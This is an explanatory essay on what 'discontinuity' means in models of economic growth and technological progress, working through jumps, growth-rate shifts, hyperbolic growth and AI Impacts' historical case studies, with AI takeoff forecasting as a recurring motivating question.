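# What "discontinuity" means in models of economic growth and technology

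## Levels, growth rates and what counts as a break

In writing on economic growth and technology, a discontinuity is a point at which some quantity, such as national output or the best score any computer program has reached on a test, departs from its past course. Economic historians argue over whether the Industrial Revolution was a discontinuity, and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) argue over whether machines with human-level ability would bring one. Two people can agree on every figure in a series and still disagree about whether it contains a discontinuity, because the word has several meanings. Some writers mean a jump, which is a one-off rise in level, and others mean a gear shift, which is a lasting change from one growth rate to another. In debates about AI, the word often means a sudden takeoff, in which capability becomes far greater or growth far faster before people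 have time to react. Some historians and economists mean a change of regime, which is a change in the relations that generate growth, such as which input is scarce, whether or not the growth figures change.

### Growth rates and the logarithmic scale

The level of a quantity is its value at a given time. Its growth rate is the proportional change in that level per unit of time, so an economy whose output goes from 100 to 103 in a year has grown by 3%. Constant growth compounds, since each year's 3% applies to a larger base. An index that starts at 100 stands at 100 × 1.03^t after t years, which is about 181 in year 20 and 326 in year 40. The doubling time depends only on the growth rate: it is log 2 divided by log 1.03, or 23.4 years, at 3% growth, and 11.9 years at 6%. (Dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer.)

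On an ordinary graph this series curves upward, and the last few years look explosive wherever the graph ends. A logarithmic scale removes this illusion by giving equal height to equal ratios, so the climb from 100 to 200 takes up the same height as the climb from 200 to 400. The logarithm of the index is log 100 + t × log 1.03, which is the equation of a straight line. Constant growth therefore appears as a straight line, and a higher constant rate as a steeper one. If the line bends upward on this scale, the growth rate is rising.

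To extrapolate is to fit a curve, called the trend, to past data and extend it to estimate what would have come next. The estimate depends a good deal on the shape of curve the forecaster chooses. Suppose the index has gone from 100 to 181 in twenty years. Extending a straight line on a linear scale gives about 261 in year 40, while extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives 326. If the index then reaches 326, it is exactly on the logarithmic trend and 25% above the linear one.

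The forecaster also has to choose how much of the past to use. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which describes the group's search for sudden advances in the history of technology, gives the example of a series that is flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards. A researcher judging the figure for 1992 may reasonably ignore the flat decades and take the trend to be linear growth since 1967. The group revisits its best guess about the trend with each new data point, and relies on its researchers' judgement of fit.

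### The mathematician's discontinuity and the forecaster's

In mathematics, a function is continuous at a point if its values stay as close as we like to its value there within a small enough neighbourhood of the point. The simplest discontinuity is a jump, where the curve approaches one value from the left and another from the right. A kink is a milder break, where the curve is continuous but its slope jumps. Both definitions apply whether or not anyone expected the break.

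In forecasting, whether an advance counts as a discontinuity depends on what was expected. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, quoted in the online post *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, says that a technological discontinuity has occurred when an advance pushes some measure of progress "substantially above what would be expected based on extrapolating past progress". She measures the size of a discontinuity in years of past progress.

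A curve can be discontinuous in the mathematical sense and still be predictable from its past, or the reverse. The essay *continuous takeoff is a bad name* gives the example of the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that has no gaps but is hard to extrapolate until there are data on both sides of its bend. The rounding function, which turns 2.4 into 2 and 2.6 into 3, jumps at regular intervals, so anyone who has seen a few of its steps can predict the next one. The essay is about the AI debate, in which the researcher Paul Christiano expects steady improvement and the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky leaves more room for large insights that are hard to foresee. Both views can be drawn as staircases, Christiano's with many low steps and Yudkowsky's with a few tall ones, so a mathematician would call both discontinuous. According to the essay, the two camps disagree about how far future progress will resemble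 past progress, and it proposes replacing "continuous" and "discontinuous" with "historical" and "ahistorical".

Those words describe the dispute better, but they leave open which history to use, and people often disagree about that. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out that technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800. A forecaster in 1800 who extended the previous century's trend would therefore have been badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson reads the much longer record as a series of growth modes, each faster than the last. If that series is the trend, another acceleration would be roughly in line with the past.

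### Why yearly figures cannot settle the matter

A table of annual output can never show a discontinuity in the mathematical sense, because it contains a finite number of points, and one can draw either a smooth curve through them or a curve with a gap between any two. If the index is 175 one year and 271 the next, output may have jumped overnight or grown by 3.7% a month for twelve months. Monthly figures would distinguish between these two cases, but not between an overnight jump and growth over several days within a month. Output is also a flow, so each annual figure adds up a whole year's production. The increase from an overnight jump at midsummer is therefore spread over two annual figures and looks like a two-year climb.

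A claim that a series contains a break is about a particular metric, over a particular time scale, compared with a particular expected trend. Statistical tests make this comparison more rigorous, but the analyst still has to choose the metric, time scale and trend.

Whether progress looks discontinuous can depend entirely on the metric. AI Impacts lists several ways to measure progress in cotton ginning (removing the seeds from cotton): the amount a machine can gin per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, the amount a worker actually gins in a day, the cost of a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of injuries. A new gin might improve the laboratory figure at once but take twenty years to affect the cost. Joel Mokyr describes the same problem for a whole country in *Editor's Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on the British Industrial Revolution. National income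 and total consumption grew gradually, while patents and cotton output grew much faster, and he sees no "test" for deciding which of them measures the Industrial Revolution. He follows the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey in treating continuity and discontinuity as rhetorical devices. That seems right when the words are used on their own, but once someone has named the series and the expected trend, whether the figures departed from that trend is a question of fact.

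Whether a change counts as a break also depends on the time scale. Textbooks usually date the Industrial Revolution from 1760 to 1830, and Jonathan Hughes, whom Mokyr quotes, objected that seventy years is too long to be called sudden. Mokyr agrees but keeps the word "revolution" because he thinks what matters is that the rate of change rose. They can both be right, since Hughes was thinking of how long the change took to live through, while Mokyr was comparing the period with the seventy years before it.

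### Four paths from the same start

To distinguish the meanings, consider an index that starts at 100. The table gives a baseline trend of 3% growth a year and four alternatives.

| Year | Baseline, 3% | Jump of 50% in year 20 | Shift to 6% in year 20 | Growth rate rises with level | Baseline output, labour's share halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 134 | 134 | 134 | 143 | 134 |
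| 20 | 181 | 271 | 181 | 250 | 181 |
| 30 | 243 | 364 | 323 | 1,000 | 243 |
| 40 | 326 | 489 | 579 | none | 326 |

The jump raises the index by 50% in year 20, after which growth returns to 3%. On a logarithmic scale, the path is two parallel lines with a step between them. The index stays 50% above the baseline permanently.

The gear shift is a kink. The index does nothing unusual in year 20 itself, and a year later it is only about 3% above the baseline, a gap that an ordinary good year could produce. It trails the jump path for the first 14 years, overtakes it in year 35, at about 433 against 422, and by year 40 stands at 579 against 489. Ranking the two events by their effect within a decade therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by their effect over a century.

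In the next column, the growth rate rises in proportion to the level. The index grows at 3% a year when it is at 100, 6% at 200 and 7.5% at 250. If the growth rate adjusts continuously, the level after t years is 100 / (1 − 0.03t). That gives 250 in year 20, 1,000 in year 30 and 10,000 in year 33. The formula reaches infinity after 33.3 years, so the table has no entry for year 40. No real economy can follow it that far. The first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2, and someone living through the later doublings could reasonably call them a sudden takeoff.

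Yet this path has no gap or kink and follows one rule throughout. It is an example of hyperbolic growth, a smooth alternative that one has to rule out before accepting any of the other readings. An observer who had only the figures for each tenth year would calculate average growth of 3.6% a year in the first decade, 5.8% in the second and 14.9% in the third, and could easily report two gear shifts. An observer who took the third decade's average as the trend would expect about 1,320 in year 32, find 2,500, and report a jump. Someone else might infer from the accelerating growth that the economy now worked by new rules. All three conclusions would be wrong, and even the sudden takeoff reading has to be checked against hyperbolic growth, because this path becomes fast without departing from its old pattern.

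The last path represents a change of regime. Output grows at 3% a year throughout, so its graph shows no break, but labour's share of income, the part that goes to workers as pay, halves between year 20 and year 40. Over those years output rises by 81% while total pay falls by about 10%. The fall in labour's share is a symptom and does not by itself prove a new regime, because the cause might be machines that replace workers, or a change in bargaining power or tax law. An economist who looked only at output would have no reason to look for a cause, since the break appears only in labour's share.

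### Departure, slope and calendar time

Arguments about discontinuity often conflate three independent questions: whether there is a departure from trend, whether the slope is steep, and whether the change happens quickly in calendar time.

A departure from trend can be slow. If an economy's growth rate rises permanently from 0.1% to 0.2% a year, the rate has doubled, which is a gear shift by any definition, but output will still take about 350 years to double. A quantity that has doubled every year for forty years is growing much faster, yet another doubling is not a departure because everyone expected it.

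The time needed to reach a given level depends on how far away it is as well as on the growth rate, so faster growth can still mean a longer wait. At 3% annual growth, a 10% rise takes a little over three years, while at 100% a thousandfold rise takes about ten. Knowing that progress is fast is therefore not enough to work out how long anyone has to prepare, unless we also know the level at which the danger or benefit begins. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies AI takeoffs by clock time alone, from minutes up to centuries, according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. A takeoff could be fast in his sense and still lie exactly on a hyperbolic trend published decades earlier.

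### Gerschenkron's list

Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian known for his work on spurts of industrial growth in nineteenth-century Europe, made an early attempt to list the meanings of discontinuity in his 1962 essay "On the Concept of Continuity in History". He did this by distinguishing five senses of continuity: constancy of direction; periodicity, where the same pattern of events returns; endogenous change, which arises from within the system; length of causal regress, or how far back an event's causes reach; and stability of the rate of change.

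All four paths have constancy of direction, since the index never falls, so none contains a break in that sense. Judged by the stability of the rate of change, the jump is a one-year interruption, the gear shift is a single permanent break, and hyperbolic growth is unstable at every moment. Yet hyperbolic growth counts as continuous in the sense of endogenous change, because its acceleration comes entirely from its own level. No growth curve can show the length of causal regress. Gerschenkron's own studies of industrialisation relied on the rate of change, and the choice of metric mattered there too. Mokyr notes that he preferred to measure growth in manufacturing rather than in the whole economy, and a spurt in one sector can be large while the national total barely changes.

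Historians still use "discontinuity" to mean more than a change in growth rate. Hewson (2019), in *Discontinuism and Its Discontents*, identifies six ideas that tend to occur together in what he calls strong discontinuism: that some feature of the modern world is recent, has shallow roots, appeared suddenly, arose through a very large change, belongs to an epoch sharply separated from the one before, and will probably not last. He thinks the six together are untenable and defends a moderate version, in which new things build on old foundations. A growth series could directly test only two of the six, suddenness and size. One of his examples is Karl Polanyi's account of nineteenth-century market society, in which land, labour and money became commodities for the first time. Polanyi's claim is about a change of regime, so steady growth in British output throughout the period would not count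 against it.

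## A jump in level: many years of progress at once

The percentage size of a jump gives little idea of how unusual it is. A 50% rise in a year would be extraordinary for national output but nearly normal for the number of transistors on a chip, which grew by about 40% a year for decades. AI Impacts therefore measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) applies this measure to the history of technology to try to learn how likely a jump in AI is.

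### Counting the years

The researchers begin with a technology that might have caused a jump and choose a metric for it, such as the pounds of cotton one person can gin in a day. They then assemble a frontier series, which gives the best result up to each date. They choose the period of the past trend and whether to treat it as linear or exponential, then calculate the past rate as the average between the trend's first and last points, rather than the slope of a best-fit line (AI Impacts, 2019). For each new record, they calculate how many years the gain since the previous record would have taken at that rate and subtract the years that actually passed. Suppose a metric had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 units five years ago, and now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the past rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

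Because of the subtraction, catching up after stagnation does not count as a discontinuity. If the same metric had stood still for a hundred years and then gained 200 units overnight, the result would be 100 years minus 100 years, or zero. People alive at the time would have seen a century of progress at once, but the series would only have returned to its trend. AI Impacts also sets aside metrics that go from zero to one. As its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out, the first scooter of a new model is infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters, which is not very informative.

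On an exponential trend, the calculation uses logarithms. A 50% jump on a 3% trend is worth log 1.5 divided by log 1.03, or 13.7 years. The index that jumps in year 20 rises from 175 in year 19 to 271 in year 20, which is 14.7 years of growth in one year: the usual one year plus the 13.7 from the jump. A researcher who treated the first nineteen years as linear growth of about 4 points a year would report a jump of 23 years.

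AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it represents at least ten years of progress and large if it represents at least a hundred. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside any plausible continuation of it. If the earlier data are sparse or erratic, even a jump of several centuries can fail this test.

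### What the search found

The group gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, consulting personal contacts, offering a bounty on its website, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. Around fifty of these remained unexamined or unfinished. The completed work covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology.

| | All of 10 years or more | Large (100 years or more) | Robust | Large and robust |
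|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

One event can cause jumps in several metrics, so the 88 discontinuities come from 63 events, and the 14 large, robust ones come from ten. Grace (2020) lists the ten in *Discontinuous progress in history*: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7. She would be surprised if closer study added or removed more than three events.

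Some famous inventions are not among the large, robust jumps. Penicillin did not produce even a ten-year jump in American syphilis deaths, partly because the earlier treatment already worked. Whitney's cotton gin produced a jump of only 10 to 25 years, and the data were too poor for it to count as robust. On average, large robust jumps made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend but contributed 14% of its total progress.

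### Bombs, superconductors, pyramids and missiles

Explosives improved very slowly before 1945. Their relative effectiveness, which is the weight of TNT needed to do the same job as a unit weight of the explosive, rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, which is another eleven doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact dates and estimates around 7,000 years, and over 3,000 on the other trends the group tried. The group thinks the large gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei is a more direct cause of the jump than the chain reaction, which starts only above a critical mass and is often given as the explanation.

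The superconductor case involves a smaller gain but a much steadier trend. A superconductor loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and the highest such temperature on record rose by 0.41 kelvin a year from the discovery of the effect in 1911 until 1986. Physicists thought the leading theory ruled out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 a ceramic reached 35 kelvin, and in 1987 a related one, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93. At the earlier rate, that gain of 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years. It took one, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* records a discontinuity of 140 years. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, a rate at which a gain of 58 kelvin takes only about ten years.

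In the records Grace uses, the height of the tallest structure rose from 5 metres to 13 over seven thousand years. The Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, then reached 62.5 metres. AI Impacts classes this jump as more than a thousand years of progress at once, and extrapolating exponentially from Grace's earlier figures gives about 11,500 years. Four more record-breaking pyramids raised the height to 146.5 metres within roughly a century. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later.

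The fourth case is the Soviet R-7, which made its first successful test flight in August 1957. It could carry a warhead across the Atlantic at about 10,000 knots, compared with 288 knots for a Lockheed Constellation aircraft in 1945, and AI Impacts puts the jump at about 500 years of progress. Grace explains that the jump had to be large because a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it cannot cross the ocean unless it is travelling at about 7,000 knots. Rockets could therefore improve for years without affecting the transatlantic record, and the first one able to cross was certain to beat it by a wide margin. Anyone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted this. Aeroplanes had made a similar jump in 1919. A Wright Flyer with enough range would have been only six years ahead of the ships in 1903, but by the time planes could fly that far they were about four times as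 fast as the best liners.

Grace remarks that a jump is often only the start of faster growth. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Superconductors and explosives both fit this pattern. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) puts the effectiveness of explosives at 5 million times that of TNT by 1960, ten more doublings in fifteen years. If the link is real, someone who has just seen a jump should expect more fast progress. She calls the link a quick observation that needs checking, and part of it may come from the method, because when a trend steepens and records are years apart, the first record on the new slope already lies well above the old line. The faster growth also may not last. It continued for about a century with the pyramids, and no larger ship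 followed the *Great Eastern* for some forty years.

### What the size depends on

A given rise counts as a larger jump when the earlier trend was slower. A 50% rise equals 406 years of progress on a trend of 0.1% a year, 41 years on a trend of 1%, and just over one year on a trend of 40%. To count as large on the 40% trend, a single advance would have to multiply the level by about 400 trillion. A large discontinuity by this measure is therefore almost impossible in a field that is already moving fast, however dramatic an advance may look to the people working in it.

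The brightness of artificial light is a good example. Argon flashes, which scientists on the Manhattan Project developed for high-speed photography of explosions, were about a thousand years ahead of trend in 1943, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity*. That trend was growth of at most 0.4% a year since the burning glasses of ancient Greece. The laser worked on an entirely different principle and eventually produced light sixteen orders of magnitude more intense, yet it registers no jump of even ten years, because the group had by then switched to a new, much steeper trend. (Grace gives the average growth after 1943 as 90% a year. The group's page on light intensity gives 190%, but sixteen orders of magnitude in 65 years fits the lower figure far better.)

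The shape of the trend can matter as much as its speed. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere, who had answered AI Impacts' call for cases, put the discontinuity at about 40 years because no ship was longer until 1899. His figure measures how long the ship's lead lasted, while the comparisons with past trends measure how surprising the ship was.

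Sempere found a similar problem with journeys around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured in proportional reductions in travel time. The linear trend would soon have reached negative travel times, which is a good reason to prefer the logarithmic one here, but in other cases neither choice is obviously wrong.

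The size of a jump also depends on the metric. The telegraph cable of 1858 put the speed of a 140-character transatlantic message 2,085 years ahead of trend. But the cable took sixteen hours to send 98 words, so a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons show no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, while the same explosive power from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 with development costs included. The comparison is rough because the TNT price excludes the rest of the bomb.

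A jump in a metric may not matter if nobody cares about that metric. Few people seem to have been trying to raise the peak intensity of light in 1943, since photographers mainly needed a lot of light in a short time. AI Impacts' own results support this objection. The 16 trends that measured a feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. AI Impacts had earlier limited its view that jumps are rare to "natural and desirable metrics", and argued that an important advance would also show up in some broader measure that people already tracked. Nuclear weapons cast doubt on this argument. Cost per ton of explosive is a broad and natural measure, but it didn't reflect the change that mattered, which was that one aircraft could now destroy a city.

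### From a collection of cases to a base rate

People suggested these cases because they looked discontinuous, so the 32% of trends that had a large, robust jump cannot be the rate for technology in general. AI Impacts treats the figure as something like an upper bound. The group wanted to learn how easy such jumps are to find and in what circumstances they arise.

Sempere tried to get closer to a true base rate in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities, read briefly about each, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He assumed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%. To get a yearly rate, he measured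 the time to each technology's first big discontinuity, starting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The average was 88 years, or roughly 1% a year for a technology that has a big discontinuity. Combining this with the 8% gives about 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random. For AI he raised the chance of a large, robust discontinuity to about 30%, and said he had no principled way of making the adjustment.

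An AI Impacts researcher replied in the comments that the two percentages measure different things. The group's 32% is the share of strong candidates that turned out to contain a large, robust jump, while Sempere's 24% is closer to the share of all technologies that would become strong candidates. The group had studied seven of the technologies Sempere rated as plausibly big, and had found large, robust jumps in three. Using that share instead of Sempere's one third would raise his 8% only to about 10%. The researcher's more damaging objection is that some entries on the list, such as robotics, are so broad that they would probably contain a jump somewhere even if jumps were very rare. Sempere found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones, but this is weak evidence against the objection because it rests on only 50 cases and one person's quick judgements.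 The 8% is best read as a sign that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare.

In the same discussion, one commenter argued that when people get better results by spending more on a method whose returns they can already predict, any discontinuity is in the investment, not the technology. Another replied that several of AI Impacts' cases were of this kind. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and Grace suspects that the Paris Gun had been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The measure doesn't separate jumps caused by spending from jumps caused by new ideas, which is reasonable if the question is whether the level jumped. A forecaster has to separate them, because budgets are often easier to watch than ideas. The first commenter also calculated that a secret AI project with ten thousand times the usual budget would have been slightly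 under four years ahead of trend, given how fast the computing power for training AI was then growing.

### Comparing a step with ordinary noise

AI Impacts' researchers judge by eye whether a departure stands out from the usual variation in a series. A statistical model can put a number on this. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

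y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and n_t is a random shock from a normal distribution with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, so a lucky year lowers the cost permanently, and the next forecast starts from the new level. In this model, a jump is one very large shock. Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift from the first and last points of the past data, as AI Impacts does for its past rate. They add K, which measures the size of an ordinary year's noise. A regression test for a level shift also compares the size of the step with the noise.

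The table applies the model to a single year that brings twenty extra years of progress. The first three rows use Farmer and Lafond's estimates, and the last uses an invented series.

| Series | Progress per year | Yearly noise, K | Size of the step, in multiples of K | Chance in any one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, US | 2% | 2% | 20 | practically none |
| Solar modules | 10% | 15% | 13 | practically none |
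| Corn, US | 2% | 17% | 2.4 | about 1 in 100 |
| Invented series | 1% | 15% | 1.3 | about 1 in 11 |

In the invented series, twenty extra years of progress means a cost 18% below what the trend implied, and chance alone would produce that about once a decade. The corn step is rarer, but a search of 38 similar series, each 34 years long, should still turn up about a dozen like it. Farmer and Lafond dropped corn from their main analysis because they could not tell whether its drift differed from zero. Dividing an ordinary fluctuation by a rate of progress that may be zero can easily give a large number of years. The step from 2 to 4,500 for nuclear weapons is too large to be an ordinary fluctuation, at about 45 times a year's noise in the price of corn.

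Gaps between records make large chance jumps even more likely. If the drift is estimated from m yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is K²(τ + τ²/m). The τ term comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. With a century of data, progress of 1% a year and noise of 5%, a 20-year jump within a single year is four standard deviations, with odds of about 1 in 30,000. If the next record comes after a ten-year gap, the standard deviation is √11 × 5%, or 16.6%, and the chance of being at least 20 years ahead rises to about 1 in 9. Grace makes the same point informally about book production, where the data points are up to a century apart and a lead of a hundred years is not very surprising.

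A jump can also be large relative to the noise but small in years of progress. Transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year in logarithms, with noise of 0.24. A shock of five standard deviations, which ordinary noise should almost never produce, would leave the cost at 30% of its expected level. Yet it amounts to only 2.4 years of progress, far below AI Impacts' threshold. Across the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, the noise, K, is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Counting in years therefore makes slowly improving technologies look more erratic than they are, because a typical year's noise is worth about one year of progress where costs fall by 10% a year and nearly three years where they fall by 1%.

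These odds are trustworthy only to the extent that real shocks behave like the model's. Farmer and Lafond tested this by making more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates, up to twenty years ahead, for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, once they allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs. Without that allowance, the predicted squared errors were too small by about half. They found clear breaks in some series but little evidence of heavy tails, meaning extreme errors that occur much more often than the model implies. Most of their data are costs of ordinary products, many of them industrial chemicals, so the results are only limited evidence that the model suits record-breaking bombs and bridges. One also has to estimate K from the years before the suspected jump. Solar modules strayed far from their trend in the early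 2000s, which raised the estimate of their noise and would make any later jump look more ordinary.

Technological progress can be plotted against something other than time. Wright's law, for example, relates a technology's cost to the total quantity produced so far, so a burst of investment that raised production might look like a jump against time but like normal progress against output. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the forecast errors from both kinds of trend and finds that they have the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. So for most of those technologies, a cost that was surprisingly low for its date was also surprisingly low for the amount produced.

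## A gear shift: a lasting change in the growth rate

Grace regards the jump in building heights at the Pyramid of Djoser as only the start of a more basic change, a gear shift in their growth. A gear shift is a kink in the trend line on a logarithmic scale. Unlike a jump, it creates a gap from the old trend that keeps widening.

If growth rises from a rate g₁ to a rate g₂ at time T, the ratio of the new path to the old trend is e^((g₂ − g₁)(t − T)), which keeps growing while the new rate lasts. An index whose annual growth shifts from 3% to 6%, compounded yearly, stands at nearly eighteen times its old trend after a century. Measured in AI Impacts' unit, years of progress at the old rate, the index's lead over that trend grows by almost one year every year.

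Smooth acceleration also produces a widening gap, so distinguishing it from a gear shift requires a record long enough to show a steady growth rate both before and after the change.

### Rostow's take-off

The American economist W. W. Rostow called the start of modern growth a "take-off", first in a 1956 article and then in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960). The book divides economic development into five stages: traditional society, the preconditions for take-off, take-off, the drive to maturity, and high mass consumption. The take-off lasts a decade or two, after which growth is a society's "normal condition". Rostow identifies the take-off by a rise in investment from about 5% of national income to 10% or more. He dates it to the two decades after 1783 in Britain, the last quarter of the nineteenth century in Japan, and the 1950s in India and China.

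Doubling investment would produce a gear shift if output always rose in proportion to capital. If each unit of yearly output needs 3.5 units of capital, net investment of 5% of income raises both capital and output by 1.4% a year, and 10% raises them by 2.9%. If the population is growing by 1.4% a year, income per head then goes from stagnation to steady growth.

Rostow's critics doubted that anyone could recognise a take-off as it happened. Kuznets (1963), in *Notes on the Take-Off*, regrets that Rostow never says what distinguishes modern growth from older kinds, and gives his own list, which includes sustained growth in both income per head and population, and the movement of workers into industry. Other economists suspected that growth had begun gradually everywhere and only looked sudden because early statistics were missing. The investment criterion had exceptions even in Rostow's account,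 since Canada and Argentina invested more than 5% before their take-offs. Nobody writing in 1960 could know whether growth that had begun in the 1950s, as in China and India, would last. China's economy was already collapsing amid famine, and India's income per head grew slowly for another two decades.

Later economists tested the idea on much better data, and the answer depended on how long they required the new growth to last. Aizenman and Spiegel (2007), in *Takeoffs*, compare three definitions:

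| Study | What counts | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Easterly | Growth per head goes from about zero to permanently above 1.5% | 9 take-offs in 127 countries |
| Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik | A sustained, rapid acceleration, even in a country already growing | More than 80 |
| Aizenman and Spiegel | Five years below 1%, then at least five years above 3%, within a decade | 131 take-offs after 241 stagnations |

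Only Easterly's definition describes a permanent change in the growth rate, and he concluded that such take-offs were probably limited to the Asian success stories. Aizenman and Spiegel count 131 take-offs, of which 46% lasted eight years or more.

Chance could account for many of the shorter accelerations. Suppose a country's income per head grows by 2% a year on average, with noise of five percentage points from year to year. Even if the underlying rate never changes, the probability that growth averages more than 3% in at least one of a given decade's two five-year halves is about 55%, close to Aizenman and Spiegel's figure of 54%. Chance is probably not the whole explanation, because countries that were open to trade during their stagnation were considerably more likely to take off. But a five-year acceleration is very weak evidence of a gear shift. Countries often escape from stagnation,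 as Rostow argued, but his claim that growth then becomes normal holds for far fewer of them.

### Gerschenkron's great spurt

Alexander Gerschenkron looked for the kink in industrial output instead of national income. His "great spurt" is a marked and sustained rise in industrial growth, from perhaps 1 or 2% a year to 4 to 6% or more. He thought the spurt would be stronger in countries that started further behind: "The more backward the country, the sharper was the angle of the kink" (quoted in St John 2021, *Gerschenkron's Model of Industrialization in the Context of Economic Backwardness*). Industrial growth was around 2 to 3% a year in Britain during its Industrial Revolution, about 6% in Germany and 8% in Russia in the 1890s.

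Gerschenkron's explanation was that a latecomer could borrow a large backlog of technology at once. It lacked some of what had helped Britain, such as private capital, but it could find substitutes, such as large banks in Germany and the state in Russia. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, sees this as a rejection of Rostow's uniform stages, and asks whether anyone still assigns Rostow's book to students. St John, however, considers Gerschenkron's model too poorly specified to be convincing.

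If industry makes up a tenth of output and everything else grows at 1%, a spurt that lifts industrial growth from 2% to 6% raises national growth only from 1.1% to 1.5%. The growth rate of an industrial index also depends on the prices used to add up different goods. Gerschenkron showed in 1951 that the official index exaggerated the growth of Soviet machinery output because it used prices from 1926–27. This bias, which economists still call the Gerschenkron effect, arises because the goods whose output grows fastest are usually those whose prices fall most, so early prices give them too much weight.

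### Level effects and growth effects

An economy can grow faster for decades and then return to its old rate. The Solow model, which the economist Robert Solow published in 1956, explains how. In a common version, output is

Y = K^(1/3) × (AL)^(2/3)

where K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. Capital has diminishing returns: doubling it while the rest stays the same raises output by only 26%. Suppose that labour grows by 1% a year and technology by 2%, and that 5% of capital wears out each year. The economy settles at 3% growth, with yearly investment equal to 8% of the capital stock, of which 5% replaces what has worn out and 3% is new.

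If the share of output that goes to investment doubles, as in Rostow's criterion, investment rises from 8% to 16% of the capital stock, and capital at first grows by 11% a year instead of 3%. Output growth rises by a third of those eight extra points, to 5.7%. But because capital is now growing faster than output, investment falls relative to the capital stock. Once capital has doubled relative to output, investment is again 8% of the capital stock and growth is back at 3%, though output remains 41% above its old trend.

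Economists call this a level effect, and it amounts to a jump spread over several decades. A growth effect is a permanent change in the growth rate, which in the Solow model requires faster growth in labour or technology. The table compares the level effect with a gear shift from 3% to 4.3%.

| Years since the change | Growth after investment doubles | Output above old trend, investment doubles | Output above old trend, gear shift |
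|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 19% | 13% |
| 20 | 3.6% | 29% | 29% |
| 40 | 3.2% | 37% | 65% |
| 60 | 3.1% | 40% | 112% |

After twenty years the two economies are equally far above the old trend, and the one with the temporary boost has been ahead for most of that time. A temporary boost is even harder to distinguish from a lasting change if investment rises gradually. When the investment share takes twenty years to double, growth reaches 3.9% in year 10 and 4.2% in year 20, which looks much like a new steady rate. It then falls to 3.6% by year 30 and 3.3% by year 40.

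A one-time rise in productivity also has a level effect. If a new method lets the same capital and labour produce 10% more, output rises by 10% at once and by about 5% more over the following decades, as the extra income pays for extra capital.

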